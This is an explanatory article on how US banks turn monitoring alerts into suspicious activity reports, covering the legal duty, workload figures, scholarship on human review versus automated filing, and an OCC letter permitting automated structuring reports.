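# Automatic filing of suspicious activity reports and the place of human review

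## How a bank's alert becomes a report to the authorities

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which a bank or other covered business tells the authorities that it suspects a crime. Many countries call it a suspicious transaction report. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act, a body of law that began with a 1970 statute, requires these businesses to file SARs with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN is the American financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses these reports. The Egmont Group, the network through which FIUs exchange information, has 182 members, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

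Banks and credit unions file more than half of all SARs, though casinos, money transfer firms, securities brokers, insurers and mortgage lenders file them too. In large banks, software does most of the monitoring. It checks transactions against a set of rules or a statistical model and raises an alert when a transaction or customer matches a rule or scores above a threshold. Traditionally, a person takes over from there. How much of that person's work a bank can automate depends on what the law requires and what the people involved in the process actually do.

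### The duty to report

The American duty rests on suspicion. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the current text of the federal rule, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000, alone or added to others, when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of these things:

- The money comes from illegal activity, or the customer means to disguise such money, as part of a plan to break federal law or avoid a reporting requirement.
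- The customer designed the transaction to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

The phrase "has reason to suspect" is the broadest. Under this wording, a bank can break the rule even if no employee suspected anything, provided the facts it had gave it reason to. The last item on the list also presupposes an examination. The rule makes the bank responsible for that examination but does not specify who, or what, within the bank must carry it out.

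FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual for US bank examiners, sets out further thresholds for when a bank is the victim of a crime or a criminal has used it. (The FFIEC is the council through which the federal banking regulators agree on examination standards.) A bank must report a crime by an insider whatever the amount, and any other crime of $5,000 or more if it can identify a suspect, or $25,000 or more if it cannot. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the department was working on higher thresholds that would also take account of how long a bank has known the customer.

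The bank has 30 calendar days to file, counting from the day it first detects facts that may be a basis for a report. If it has no suspect by then, it may take another 30 days to find one, but it must always file within 60 days. If the matter is urgent, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, it must also telephone the police at once. According to the FFIEC, an alert alone does not start the filing period, because an inheritance or a house sale can also trigger one. The period begins only when a review, which a person performs in most banks, has led the bank to conclude that the transaction is suspicious.

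Unlike a SAR, a currency transaction report is due whenever a customer's cash deposits or withdrawals come to more than $10,000 in one business day, whether or not anything looks wrong. If a large cash deposit is also suspicious, the bank files both reports. A computer can apply the $10,000 test as well as a clerk can, because the test needs only the amount and type of each transaction. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request; Renewal Without Change* (2020), a notice that estimates the paperwork behind SARs, distinguishes the currency report, which follows objective criteria, from the SAR, which takes research and subjective analysis. So banks' ability to produce currency reports by machine is little evidence that they could do the same with SARs.

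The two reports are connected by the offence of structuring, which is splitting cash transactions to stay below the amount at which a bank must report them. Structuring is illegal even if the cash was obtained legally. It also seems the easiest activity to catch with a simple rule, so it is a good example to follow from alert to report.

### One cash deposit, from alert to police

Suppose the owner of a small restaurant deposits $9,400 in cash into her business account on Monday, $9,200 on Wednesday and $9,600 on Friday. Her deposits don't exceed $10,000 on any day, so the bank doesn't have to file a currency transaction report.

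Friday's deposit triggers a rule. The FFIEC gives examples of the filters that banks use. One picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another adds up smaller sums over a period such as 15 days. A bank that looked only for days above $10,000 would miss the pattern. More adaptive systems compare the account with its own past or with a peer group, in this case other restaurants. Both comparisons can mislead, since an account may have behaved oddly from the day it opened.

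A first reviewer now opens the alert and asks whether it points to a real risk or is a false positive, which at this stage means an alert that staff judge harmless. Cash transactions near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a SAR, according to answers published by FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators. The bank also needs some reason to think that the customer is *trying* to avoid the currency report. A restaurant that opens six days a week, takes about $4,700 a day in cash and banks it every second working day will make deposits like these without trying to avoid the report.

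If the reviewer is not satisfied, the alert becomes a case, and an investigator gathers earlier statements, public records, news, and what the owner said about her business when she opened the account. The investigator may also ask her where the money comes from. This work can turn up facts that were not in the alert. She may answer that her insurer covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the premises, which would make the three deposits look innocent. Or the investigator may find that her card takings have been flat for a year while her cash takings have tripled, which would make the same deposits look much worse.

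The investigator writes up the findings with a recommendation, and an officer or committee makes the final decision on whether to file. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place; that is the job of the police. FFIEC calls the filing decision "an inherently subjective judgment", so it tells examiners to check whether the bank has a sound process and not to second-guess individual decisions.

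If the bank decides to report the activity, someone fills in the form. Most of it is names, dates, amounts and tick-boxes. The free-text part, called the narrative, explains what happened and why it is suspicious, and is the only place where an outsider can find the bank's reasoning. Most narratives are short. FinCEN found that 44% of the SARs businesses filed in 2019 had a narrative of half a page or less, and another 39% had one of no more than a page.

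The bank then sends the report electronically to FinCEN. FinCEN receives millions of filings a year, from which its analysts produced about 540 analytical reports for police and other users in fiscal year 2025. The filings mostly sit in a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search through FinCEN's own tool. Users ran about 2.5 million searches that way, and federal agencies with a direct data connection ran another 61 million. Criminal investigators from the IRS, the US tax agency, also lead or join review teams in 94 federal judicial districts. These teams meet regularly to pick out promising reports and assign them to an agency. The restaurant owner's SAR may reach a detective within weeks, come up years later when someone searches her name, or never be read.

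Meanwhile the bank has to decide what to do about her account. Filing does not require it to close the account. FFIEC leaves that choice to the bank, though the police sometimes ask a bank in writing to keep an account open so that they can watch it.

### Secrecy and safe harbour

The bank will not tell the owner that it has reported her. US law forbids a bank and its staff to disclose a SAR, or anything that would reveal that one exists, to the person it concerns. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which four regulators of banks and credit unions co-signed, explains that the rule exists because a leak could warn suspects, make banks reluctant to report, and endanger the people who file.

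The secrecy covers the report but not the underlying facts. A bank may discuss the deposits with the owner, ask about her source of funds, and tell her that it is closing her account over suspected fraud. This is legal even if a well-informed customer could guess that the bank had filed a report. However, she has no chance to read the report and correct it.

The customer also cannot easily sue, because a legal safe harbour protects those who file a suspicious activity report from civil liability. FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Suspicious Activity Report (BSA-SAR)* (2017) reproduces the statutory wording in its instructions for the form. This wording shields the institution, its directors and its employees from liability to any person for the disclosure, or for failing to tell the customer about it. It also covers voluntary reports that no rule required. The protection is meant to spare a bank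 from weighing a possible lawsuit each time it has doubts about a customer, but it is unsettled how far it extends when no person had doubts about the customer. The wording concerns the disclosure and does not mention other actions the bank takes, such as closing the customer's account.

Secrecy prevents customers from objecting to a report, and safe harbour protects the bank from being sued over it. The remaining checks are mostly inside the bank. An innocent customer's protection depends almost entirely on the reviewer who can close the alert, the investigator who can find an innocent explanation, such as an insurance policy, and the officer who can decline to file.

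### Who decides, and at which point

In decision support, the software raises an alert and a person decides whether to report. This is also called having a "human in the loop". In decision replacement, the software's output takes effect without a person deciding the case, so the human is "out of the loop". Scholars of crime control disagree about how firm the distinction is, but it is useful as a first classification.

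Software can replace human review either by filing reports or by closing alerts. In automatic filing, an alert leads to a report that gives the customer's name to the police without any investigation by a person. In automatic closure, software suppresses, discards or never escalates an alert, so no one considers reporting the customer. The public tends to worry about automatic filing, though automatic closure is much easier to introduce without anyone noticing.

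The choice between human and machine comes up separately at least seven times, from the deposit to the bank's last dealings with the customer.

| Point in the chain | Decision support | Decision replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Raising alerts | Staff read lists of transactions that software has filtered | Software scans the transactions, and nobody looks at those that trip no rule |
| Closing alerts | A reviewer reads the alert and judges it harmless | Software discards alerts with low scores |
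| Investigating | An investigator uses software to collect records and draws the conclusion | Software collects the records and produces the conclusion |
| Deciding to file | An officer or committee decides | A score above a set level counts as the decision |
| Writing | A person writes or edits the narrative | Software completes the form and the narrative |
| Sending | An employee releases the report | The system transmits it with no release |
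| Acting on the account | A manager decides whether to restrict or close it | The alert or the filing triggers the restriction |

Banks automated some of these steps long ago. Large banks generate most alerts by machine, so whoever sets the threshold decides for thousands of customers at once that nobody will review them. Sending reports is also largely automated. About 85% of SARs in 2019 reached FinCEN in batch files, each containing many reports, and FinCEN noted that submitting them this way may be nearly instantaneous. Writing was partly automated by then too. When FinCEN sampled reports from two of the largest filers outside banking, it found that 94% of the long narratives were long because they included lists of transactions that the filer appeared to have tracked automatically. The current dispute is about the steps in the middle rows of the table, where someone has to make a decision.

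"Human review" is also ambiguous, because a bank can use the term for three different arrangements. In the first, a person reviews every case before anything takes effect. In the second, software handles the ordinary cases, and rules called guardrails send the exceptions to a human investigator. In the third, a person checks a sample of the finished cases to see whether the system works.

Reviewing every case is the only one of these options that gives each customer a human judgement, although a reviewer with a long queue may drift into approving whatever the software proposes, even when they should question it (automation bias). Reviewing exceptions works only as well as the guardrails that select them. If nobody foresaw that a restaurant might have an insurance limit on its cash, no guardrail will hold its case for review.

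Reviewing a sample afterwards is too late to help a customer whose report has already been sent, and it can easily miss rare errors. Suppose that software closes alerts automatically and is wrong to close one in every 1,000. A random sample of 100 closed alerts has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095). The bank would have to sample roughly 3,000 for a 95% chance, and the checker would still have to recognise the mistake.

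The choice of what to sample matters just as much. Checking only filed reports can reveal innocent people who were reported, but not criminals whom the bank failed to report. The examination procedures in FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* sensibly have examiners follow an alert through the whole process and sample decisions *not* to file as well as filed reports. Examiners also pick customer accounts, look for unusual activity, and then check whether the monitoring system caught it. Only this last step can reveal that the system failed to raise an alert.

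### Reports, alerts and hours

Banks want automation because the workload is large and growing. FinCEN counted 2.75 million SARs in calendar year 2019 and 4.37 million in 2022. Its fiscal-year total rose from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, compared with 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), an advisory firm's summary of FinCEN data, gives a lower figure of 4.1 million for calendar 2025. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million of those. Both tallies have been rising, but their periods overlap by nine months, so they probably do not cover quite the same filings.

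Six banks and four money services businesses filed nearly half of all SARs in 2019, while more than half of the 12,148 filers submitted fewer than ten each. Automatic filing could change how whole departments work at the ten largest filers, but a small-town bank that files eight reports a year has little to gain from it.

FinCEN assumed that 42% of the cases banks open end in a SAR, so 58% do not. It took the figure from a 2018 paper by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, which had asked 13 banks for estimates. FinCEN applied the figure to every kind of filer because it had nothing better. The figure leaves out alerts that a first reviewer closed before they became cases. FinCEN gave no rate for those, saying it lacked detailed data on the early stages, so its estimate does not show what share of all alerts end without a report.

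A bank cannot limit its alerts solely to the number its existing staff can review, because FFIEC's procedures direct examiners to check for this. A bank with more alerts therefore needs more reviewers or more software.

FinCEN estimates that one report takes 1.98 hours, while the Bank Policy Institute estimates 21.41. Most of the difference comes from what each organization counts.

FinCEN divided the process into six stages: running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts, building cases from alerts, reviewing the cases, documenting decisions not to file, and filing. Its time estimate covers only the last three. It allowed 20 minutes to consider a new case and 25 minutes to write down why a case did not merit a report, then added time for drafting, filing and storing. FinCEN assumed these times and did not measure them. For 2019 they gave 1.87 million hours of case review, 1.34 million hours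 of documenting non-reports and about 2.24 million hours of filing work, an average of 1.98 hours for each of 2.75 million reports. About a quarter of the total is for documenting decisions not to file, which FinCEN and the regulators said in 2025 the law does not require.

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request; Renewal Without Change* (2024) kept the figure because no commenter had supplied specific data against it. Multiplying it by the number of reports filed in 2022 gave a total of 8.6 million hours and $327 million a year for all filers.

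The Bank Policy Institute (2024) responded to FinCEN's estimate with a survey of 15 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets. Each bank added up the yearly working hours of everyone who reviews alerts, investigates, drafts, files or checks quality, and divided the total by the number of money-laundering SARs it had filed. The total included hours spent on work that led to no report. The institute left out the teams that design the monitoring systems, so its figure doesn't cover all the work either. In July the Bank Policy Institute (2024) and other trade groups complained that FinCEN had not changed its estimate in response.

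The institute represents banks that would gain from a lighter reporting duty, so a high estimate helps its case. Its respondents supplied their own figures and are among the largest and most complex institutions in the country, so the average of 21.41 hours per SAR should not be applied to money transfer shops. Still, FinCEN concedes that its own estimate is incomplete, and alert review and investigation are plainly part of the job. The institute's figure is probably closer to the time a big bank spends on a report from alert to filing.

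If so, most of the hours go into alerts and investigations, before anyone decides whether to file. A bank that automated only the final decision would save little. The large savings come from closing alerts and investigating cases without people, and those are the steps at which someone might have found out about the insurance policy.

### Two kinds of mistake

A reporting system can make two kinds of error: reporting innocent customers and missing guilty ones. With any given software, lowering the score required for filing catches more criminals but also reports more innocent customers. Reducing both errors at once requires better information about each case, and an investigator's main job is to supply it.

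Reporting an innocent person mostly harms that person. Her name goes into a database open to hundreds of agencies, she may lose her account, and the law keeps her from finding out about the report or suing over it. The police and the FIU also have one more report to sort through, while the bank suffers very little harm.

Failing to report a guilty customer hurts the victims of the crime first, and the public, but the bank can suffer too. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties on TD Bank, the cash carrier Brink's and a California casino for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank weighing this risk against that of reporting an innocent customer has an obvious reason to file when in doubt. The FFIEC's manual slightly weakens that reason. Under its guidance, examiners should not criticise a bank that followed its procedures and decided against filing, unless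 the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This leniency assumes that the bank has an established process and that somebody followed it to reach a decision.

It is hard to know how often either mistake happens. FinCEN measures the reports' usefulness by working backwards from investigations. Of the cases that the tax agency's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6% had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing on the main subject, and 11.7% began with such a filing. Those shares are respectable, but they do not show what became of the other reports. Subjects of FBI investigations in the five programmes that FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,000 of the year's SARs, or roughly one in 240. The rest are not all wasted, because other agencies also use the reports and an old SAR can become valuable later. A report that leads to no charge may describe an innocent customer,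 a guilty one whom nobody pursued, or a case still open. The customer never hears of the report and the bank rarely learns the outcome, so neither can tell which of these is true.

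## Decision support and decision replacement in the study of crime control

In *AI Generated Money Laundering Alerts as Probable Cause in Criminal Law?*, Leffer and Sommerer (2024) apply the distinction between decision support and decision replacement to suspicious activity reports (SARs). They write that in most banks the software only supports the decision to report, and that it would replace that decision "if an alarm from the system automatically led to the submission of the SAR". They add that this was not happening at the time, but cite no evidence for that.

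Both work at the University of Halle-Wittenberg in Germany on MaLeFiz, a government-funded project that uses machine learning to search for conspicuous transactions. The conference re:publica (2024) introduced Sommerer as a developer of an anti-money-laundering AI. So neither wants banks to give up automation.

Their definition covers filing but not closure. They list three ways for a bank to use machine learning: on top of its existing rules to reduce false alarms, beside those rules to catch people who deliberately evade them, or in place of the rules. They treat the choice between support and replacement as a further question. But software that reduces false alarms can in effect close alerts automatically, even in a bank where a person approves every report.

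Other scholars also find it hard to keep decision support and decision replacement apart. Momsen and Rennert (2020), in *Big Data-Based Predictive Policing and the Changing Nature of Criminal Justice*, used the terms "decision preparation" and "decision substitution", and thought that substitution was already partly happening. Researchers at IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, interviewed German police investigators and data analysts and speak of several humans in the loop, because many people's decisions go into one result. That description also fits a suspicious activity report, which many people may handle, and each of them can assume that someone else has thought it through.

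### Sommerer's "thoughtlessness"

Leffer and Sommerer's footnote on decision replacement cites Sommerer's earlier book, *Self-imposed Algorithmic Thoughtlessness and the Automation of Crime Control* (2022), from page 146 onward. The book is about predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime, and in particular about software that scores individual people. It is the English version of a doctoral thesis, *Personenbezogenes Predictive Policing* (2020).

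Schiemann (2022), in *Lucia Sommerer*, a review of the German edition, sets out the legal reasoning. German police may take steps against a danger when facts point to one. Sommerer accepts that a risk score is such a fact, but holds that an officer must still use it to make their own forecast. The police may look into the danger further only if the officer also suspects one. On this reading, current law permits the programs only as decision support. Sommerer also holds that an error in the software always makes a police measure based on it unlawful, even if the officer acted in good faith.

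Legally requiring an officer to make the decision achieves little if the officer no longer thinks about it. Sommerer warns that if people use the technology without reflection, crime control may fall into "self-imposed algorithmic thoughtlessness". The idea comes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who described Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, as thoughtless rather than stupid, meaning that he did his job without considering what he was doing.

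*Self-imposed Algorithmic Thoughtlessness* approaches this through social psychology, especially moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their usual scruples. Software can act as a "moral buffer" between an official and the person affected. It can also turn from a tool into an authority, so the official no longer feels responsible. The book also points to deskilling, opaque algorithms and the impression that the machine has knowledge beyond human reach. Sommerer's later article, *Selbstauferlegte algorithmische Gedankenlosigkeit* (2023), links the theme to the automated screening of air passengers' data.

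The same thing could plausibly happen in a bank. The reviewer who opens the alert about the restaurant's three cash deposits has a risk score and a long queue, and he will never meet the owner. Like the bank, he risks more by closing an alert than by passing it on. After years of agreeing with scores, he has little practice judging a customer's explanation. If the software can't show why it gave a high score, he has nothing specific to disagree with.

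The reviewer is in the loop throughout this story, so having a human reviewer in name only may not help. The book discusses the human in the loop among the arguments against making algorithms transparent. Presumably the argument is that nobody needs to look inside the software if a person makes the final decision. If Sommerer is right about thoughtlessness, that argument fails, because the person needs to see the reasons for the software's output to really make that decision.

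All this is a hypothesis about behaviour, and Arendt can't tell us how often it holds. Reviewers who spend their days on false alarms may instead learn to distrust the software, and then they risk dismissing an alert about a real criminal.

According to Schiemann, Sommerer thinks politics is unlikely to stop the spread of these systems in Germany, so she proposes minimum requirements rather than a ban. A bank could meet some of them easily. Developers would have to log how they chose the training data, the input variables, the threshold for high risk, and the balance between false positives and false negatives. Anyone who receives a score would also receive the system's error rates, the frequency of the offence in the population, and the inputs that mattered most in the case.

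Sommerer sets other requirements that conflict with how banks report suspicions. She would let the police ask for a score only in an individual case, when there is a concrete danger to something especially important, whereas a bank's software monitors all customers. She would also have the authorities tell people which inputs drove their score and let them challenge it in court. The secrecy of American SARs rules out both. Sommerer wrote these rules for police forces, which have powers over people that banks lack, so weaker rules might be enough for a bank. But if customers can't learn what drove their scores or challenge them in court, more depends on the quality of the review inside the bank.

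### Can an alert justify a search?

Leffer and Sommerer's main question is whether an alert, once it reaches the police, is enough on its own to justify a search or a wiretap. If it is, the police could seek a warrant as soon as the alert arrives; otherwise, they must first collect more information by less intrusive means.

They call the threshold "probable cause", the Fourth Amendment standard for a search warrant in the US, and treat a provision of the German code of criminal procedure as its equivalent. The two match only roughly, because the German provision obliges prosecutors to act once there are sufficient factual indications of a crime, and opening an investigation is an earlier step than searching someone's home. An alert might justify an investigation but not a warrant.

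For German law, they start with an older dispute about preventive detention, which allows a court to keep a dangerous offender locked up after the full sentence. In 2000 the Federal Court of Justice decided that judges may consider statistics as one factor but must also examine the individual offender's personality, behaviour and surroundings. German scholars have said much the same about suspicion. Bach, for example, objects that a decision based on statistics would rest on a mere "suspicion of suspicion".

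Suppose, for example, that four in ten restaurants in a district launder money. The police would have good reason to pay attention to the district, but everything they knew about any one owner would be equally true of the honest ones. An alert about an owner's three deposits just under $10,000 is better evidence, because it uses something she did. But the inference from her deposits to a crime still comes from what other customers did.

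US law also requires facts about the individual. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer who stops and frisks someone must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", and under later decisions courts must consider the totality of the circumstances with common sense. Leffer and Sommerer conclude that statistics alone are not enough. The decisions they cite don't fully support that conclusion, since neither involved a statistical tool. *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) concerned an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing in drugs, and *United States v. Cortez* (1981) concerned border officers' conclusions from footprints in the desert. The Supreme Court has also said repeatedly that suspicion is a matter of probabilities, and that probable cause doesn't require a belief to be more likely right than wrong.

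Does machine learning deserve better treatment than older statistics? Leffer and Sommerer give three reasons why not.

One argument for human review is that a model can't consider the totality of the circumstances, because it receives only the kinds of information its designers chose. If insurance policies are not among the inputs, for example, the model can't account for the limit they place on a restaurant's cash. German administrative law allows officials to fully automate a decision only if it leaves no discretion and no room for assessment, and suspicion of a crime hardly meets that condition. Michael Rich (2016), in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, grants that an algorithm can weigh disparate facts together and draw a conclusion about guilt, as an officer would. But he argues that its prediction is still one fact among several, and that a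 person must do the overall assessment.

The point about fixed inputs holds for a model that scores transactions, but it is weaker for AI agents that can search public records and news. Much like a human investigator, such an agent could find the insurance policy if it looked in the right place or asked the right question.

The second reason is that AI can't justify its results. Leffer and Sommerer draw on Kiel Brennan-Marquez's *"Plausible Cause"* (2017), which argues that judges must be able to examine an explanation for a search, so that they can test whether it is intelligible, compare it with the best innocent account, and check that it is consistent with the Constitution and other legal values. Accuracy is not enough for this, because a model could be right nine times out of ten and still have singled out the restaurant owner by her customers' nationality, and a judge who saw only the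 score wouldn't know.

How much this matters depends on the software. A rule that picks out repeated cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 can be explained in a sentence, whereas even experts may be unable to explain a neural network's score. Language models can now write fluent reasons for an alert, but a judge would still need to know whether those reasons had anything to do with why the alert was raised.

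The third reason is that the police normally need a suspicion before they search large amounts of someone's data, whereas transaction monitoring searches everyone's data to produce the suspicion. Leffer and Sommerer say this turns the principle upside down, and they see recent German and European court rulings as pointing towards strict limits. I find this the most serious of the three reasons, but it is an objection to monitoring itself. It would also apply if bank clerks read every statement by hand, and a human reviewer at the end wouldn't resolve it.

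A model can process far more data than a person and may detect patterns that people miss. This is an advantage against layering, in which launderers hide money by moving it through many small, innocent-looking steps. Leffer and Sommerer conclude that, as legal scholarship stands, an AI money-laundering alert doesn't amount to probable cause by itself and should be one element in a human assessment. They found only one scholar, Peters (2023), who expressly accepts such an alert as sufficient.

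In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), however, the US Supreme Court unanimously accepted that an alert from a trained drug-detection dog can provide probable cause to search a vehicle, provided that the dog has proved reliable in a controlled setting and the defendant can contest its reliability. A dog can't explain itself or consider the totality of the circumstances. Leffer and Sommerer compare an AI that detects money laundering to a tracking dog.

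The comparison fails on reliability. Trainers can hide drugs in some cars and not in others and count how often the dog is right. For most customers, nobody knows whether they are laundering money. Leffer and Sommerer cite estimates that up to 99% of SARs are false positives, by which they mean reports that did not suffice for an indictment. They say that only 0.5% of reports in Germany have consequences in criminal law, although the counts they give, about 1,100 judgments or indictments from about 340,000 reports, come to 0.3%. Since a report that leads to no charge isn't necessarily wrong, these figures establish neither that alerts are unreliable nor that they have a track record like the dog's. The figures also mostly describe reports that a person had approved, so they give no reason to trust human review either.

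### A report is not a search

Someone could accept everything Leffer and Sommerer say about warrants and still favour automatic filing, because a report doesn't authorise anyone to search the restaurant. The threshold for filing is also lower. German courts require that objective facts suggest concealment and that a criminal origin can't be ruled out, while a "reason to suspect" satisfies the US rule. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment argument has little force at this stage, since the Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that the amendment doesn't protect a customer's records held by a bank.

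Leffer and Sommerer themselves seem fairly unconcerned about this stage. They conclude that AI at the banks is promising because better reports would make the work of the FIU and the police easier. They leave open whether a fully automated system will one day replace the human decision-maker.

Nor does human suspicion escape probability. Take 100,000 customers, of whom 100 launder money, and software that flags 90% of the launderers and only 1% of everyone else. (These numbers are invented, and generous to the software.) It flags 90 launderers and 999 innocent people, so a flagged customer has about an 8% chance of being guilty:

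90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 0.083

About one in twelve people flagged is a launderer, up from 0.1%. That may be enough for a confidential report, but it is surely too little for a search. Sommerer wants officers to know how common an offence is before they interpret a score, because a system that catches 90% of launderers can still be wrong about eleven of every twelve people it flags.

An investigator starts with the same odds but can change them by finding new information. Someone has to investigate between the alert and the search. If the bank doesn't, the financial intelligence unit or the police must, and they know less about the customer and have reports from many banks to read.

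No fixed probability marks the point at which a bank must report, but Sommerer (2018) argued in *The presumption of innocence's Janus head in data driven government* that the state's algorithmic risk assessments should have to meet a uniform standard of certainty. She also argued that the presumption of innocence should apply before a trial as well as during it. Her later German book took a different view, at least for policing that aims to prevent harm. According to Schiemann, she concluded there that the presumption can't apply to such policing and that the limits on it come mainly from the constitutional right to control one's personal data.

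A report differs from a search, but it can become part of the grounds for one, and then it matters what the reader takes the report to be. In *Strange Loops*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human is actually involved in a decision from whether one appears to be, which people usually treat as the same question. Some systems seem to involve human judgement but don't, and some supposedly automatic ones have people working out of sight. Either mismatch makes it harder for individuals to know what they are dealing with and for the public to govern the technology.

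Automatic filing could easily create the first mismatch. A detective who reads in a report that some deposits have "no apparent lawful purpose" will assume that somebody looked for one. If the detective repeats this in a warrant application, a judge may give weight to a judgement that nobody made. Rich's condition, that a person must weigh the prediction together with other facts, would then seem to have been met twice, although nobody had met it. A line on the form saying whether anyone investigated would largely fix this.

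Leffer and Sommerer also worry that private banks are doing the state's task of finding criminals, with software from other private companies. Again, much of this private involvement predates AI. The reporting duty turned bank employees into what one scholar, Thompson, called a "White-Collar Police Force", and a bank's human investigators are private actors too.

Automation adds a second company, the vendor. The vendor may treat its model as a trade secret, and the bank may lack the expertise to question it. Sommerer's book describes these as two of three layers of opacity, the third being the complexity of the algorithm itself. Disclosure would remove only the secrecy. A bank that files whatever the vendor's model flags may be unable to explain why it reported someone, even if it wants to.

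### The people who write the rule

Automatic filing still relies on human judgement, because somebody has to decide what the software will count as suspicious. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues (2016), reports an experiment that showed how much room this leaves for judgement, even with a law as simple as the speed limit.

Researchers fitted a car with a sensor and recorded its speed over an hour-long commute. They asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write software that would compare the recorded speeds with the limits and issue mock tickets. They told one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent, and gave a third a detailed specification that had been through legal review. For the same drive, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The specification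 narrowed the differences but didn't remove them.

The differences could come from questions such as whether one mile an hour over the limit is an offence, and whether five minutes of speeding is one offence or several hundred. A police officer settles these questions at the roadside, usually without noticing, but a programmer has to settle them in advance for everybody. Part of the spread reflects the researchers' instructions, since enforcing the letter of a law is a different task from enforcing its intent. The programmers also weren't lawyers, and they faced no complaints from real drivers. But even with exact data and an exact limit, they had to make choices that the law left open.

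Structuring is much harder to code than speeding, because the offence depends on the customer's purpose. A bank that looks for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000 over 15 days could have chosen a different range or period. Machine learning also involves such choices. As Schiemann reports, Sommerer insists that a model doesn't emerge spontaneously from data. People steer a process with many stages, and they make value judgements about what to predict and which mistakes to tolerate.

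Removing human review therefore moves human judgment to the design stage, where decisions are general. A designer can think about restaurants as a class, perhaps with more care and better advice than a busy reviewer has, but can't ask a particular owner about her insurance.

### What speaks for automation

Judging in general terms also has advantages. Two reviewers may treat the same three deposits differently, and one reviewer may treat them differently on Monday morning and Friday evening. Fixed software gives the same answer each time, and a customer's accent on the telephone doesn't affect it. Galli's *Law Enforcement and Data-Driven Predictions at the National and EU Level* lists other benefits that supporters expect in law enforcement, including speed, more precise risk analysis and the discovery of unexpected correlations.

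The value of consistency depends on the rule being applied. *The Risks of Risk Aversion* (2022), a chapter on automation in policing, says it is idealistic to expect AI to reduce or even eliminate human error, racism and sexism in criminal justice, and warns that the technology may amplify existing faults. A prejudiced model harms more customers than a prejudiced reviewer does, because its prejudice affects every similar customer rather than only those whose files reach one person.

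Even so, bias is easier to find in a model than in a human reviewer. A tester can run thousands of accounts through the model, change only the names or nationalities, and see whether the scores differ. Nobody can do that with a reviewer, who will remember the file or guess the purpose of the test. But this advantage exists only if someone has access to the model and runs the tests. Sommerer doubts that lawsuits will be enough, because the person affected would have to show unequal treatment and then rebut a statistical justification for it. She wants an independent public body to check the algorithms systematically, before the police use them and regularly afterwards. The case for such a body is even stronger for a bank's customers, because they don't know that there is anything to sue over.

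Agapito, Miranda and Januário, in *On the Potentialities and Limitations of Autonomous Systems in Money Laundering Control*, illustrate the volume of reports with Brazil's FIU, which had 31 employees under a 2017 decree. Fifteen of them analysed and supervised suspicious activity reports, of which there were almost 1.5 million, or about 100,000 for each analyst. Software ranks the cases by risk, and the riskier ones get more attention. Agapito, Miranda and Januário think the unit couldn't do its job without this ranking, but they warn that it depends on information of varying quality from banks and others.

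Leffer and Sommerer compare the machine with a person who considers all the circumstances and responds to whatever is unusual about the case. Some investigators do work like that. But FinCEN's paperwork estimate allows 20 minutes to consider a new case, and a reviewer who spends that time reading the same transactions the software processed, without speaking to the customer, has no more information about the circumstances than the software does.

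## A US bank's request to file reports without an investigator

In February 2019 an American bank asked the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, whether it could file one common type of report without an investigator's review. Jonathan Gould, the OCC's chief counsel, answered seven months later in *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), which the OCC published without the bank's name. He concluded that automatically reporting possible structuring, "based solely on an alert", would be consistent with the OCC's rules under certain conditions.

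Structuring was an obvious place to start because it is common and relatively simple to investigate. It made up about 18% of SAR activity in a 2018 survey, according to Covington's *OCC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Automation of Certain SAR Filings* (2019), a law firm's summary of the letter. The Bank Policy Institute's *Exemptions to Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2021) contrasts it with terrorist financing, corruption and human trafficking, where the police often want a bank to trace whole networks of people. Automating structuring reports would therefore relieve a bank's investigators of a large share of their reports but save a smaller share of their time.

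### From alert to report without a person

The proposal covered only US consumers' accounts. Software would scan them for a limited set of structuring patterns that the bank had defined in advance. The published letter does not disclose these patterns. If an alert concerned only possible structuring and no guardrail removed it, the software would fill in the form, write the narrative and file the report, generally within 30 days of the alert.

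The narrative would give the customer's name, accounts, length of time with the bank and, if known, job. It would also list or summarise the cash transactions, with dates and branches, and the report would include a data file of all the transactions. The bank told the OCC that its structuring reports already contained the same information. These facts would be copied from the bank's records, whereas language models can now write reasoned accounts.

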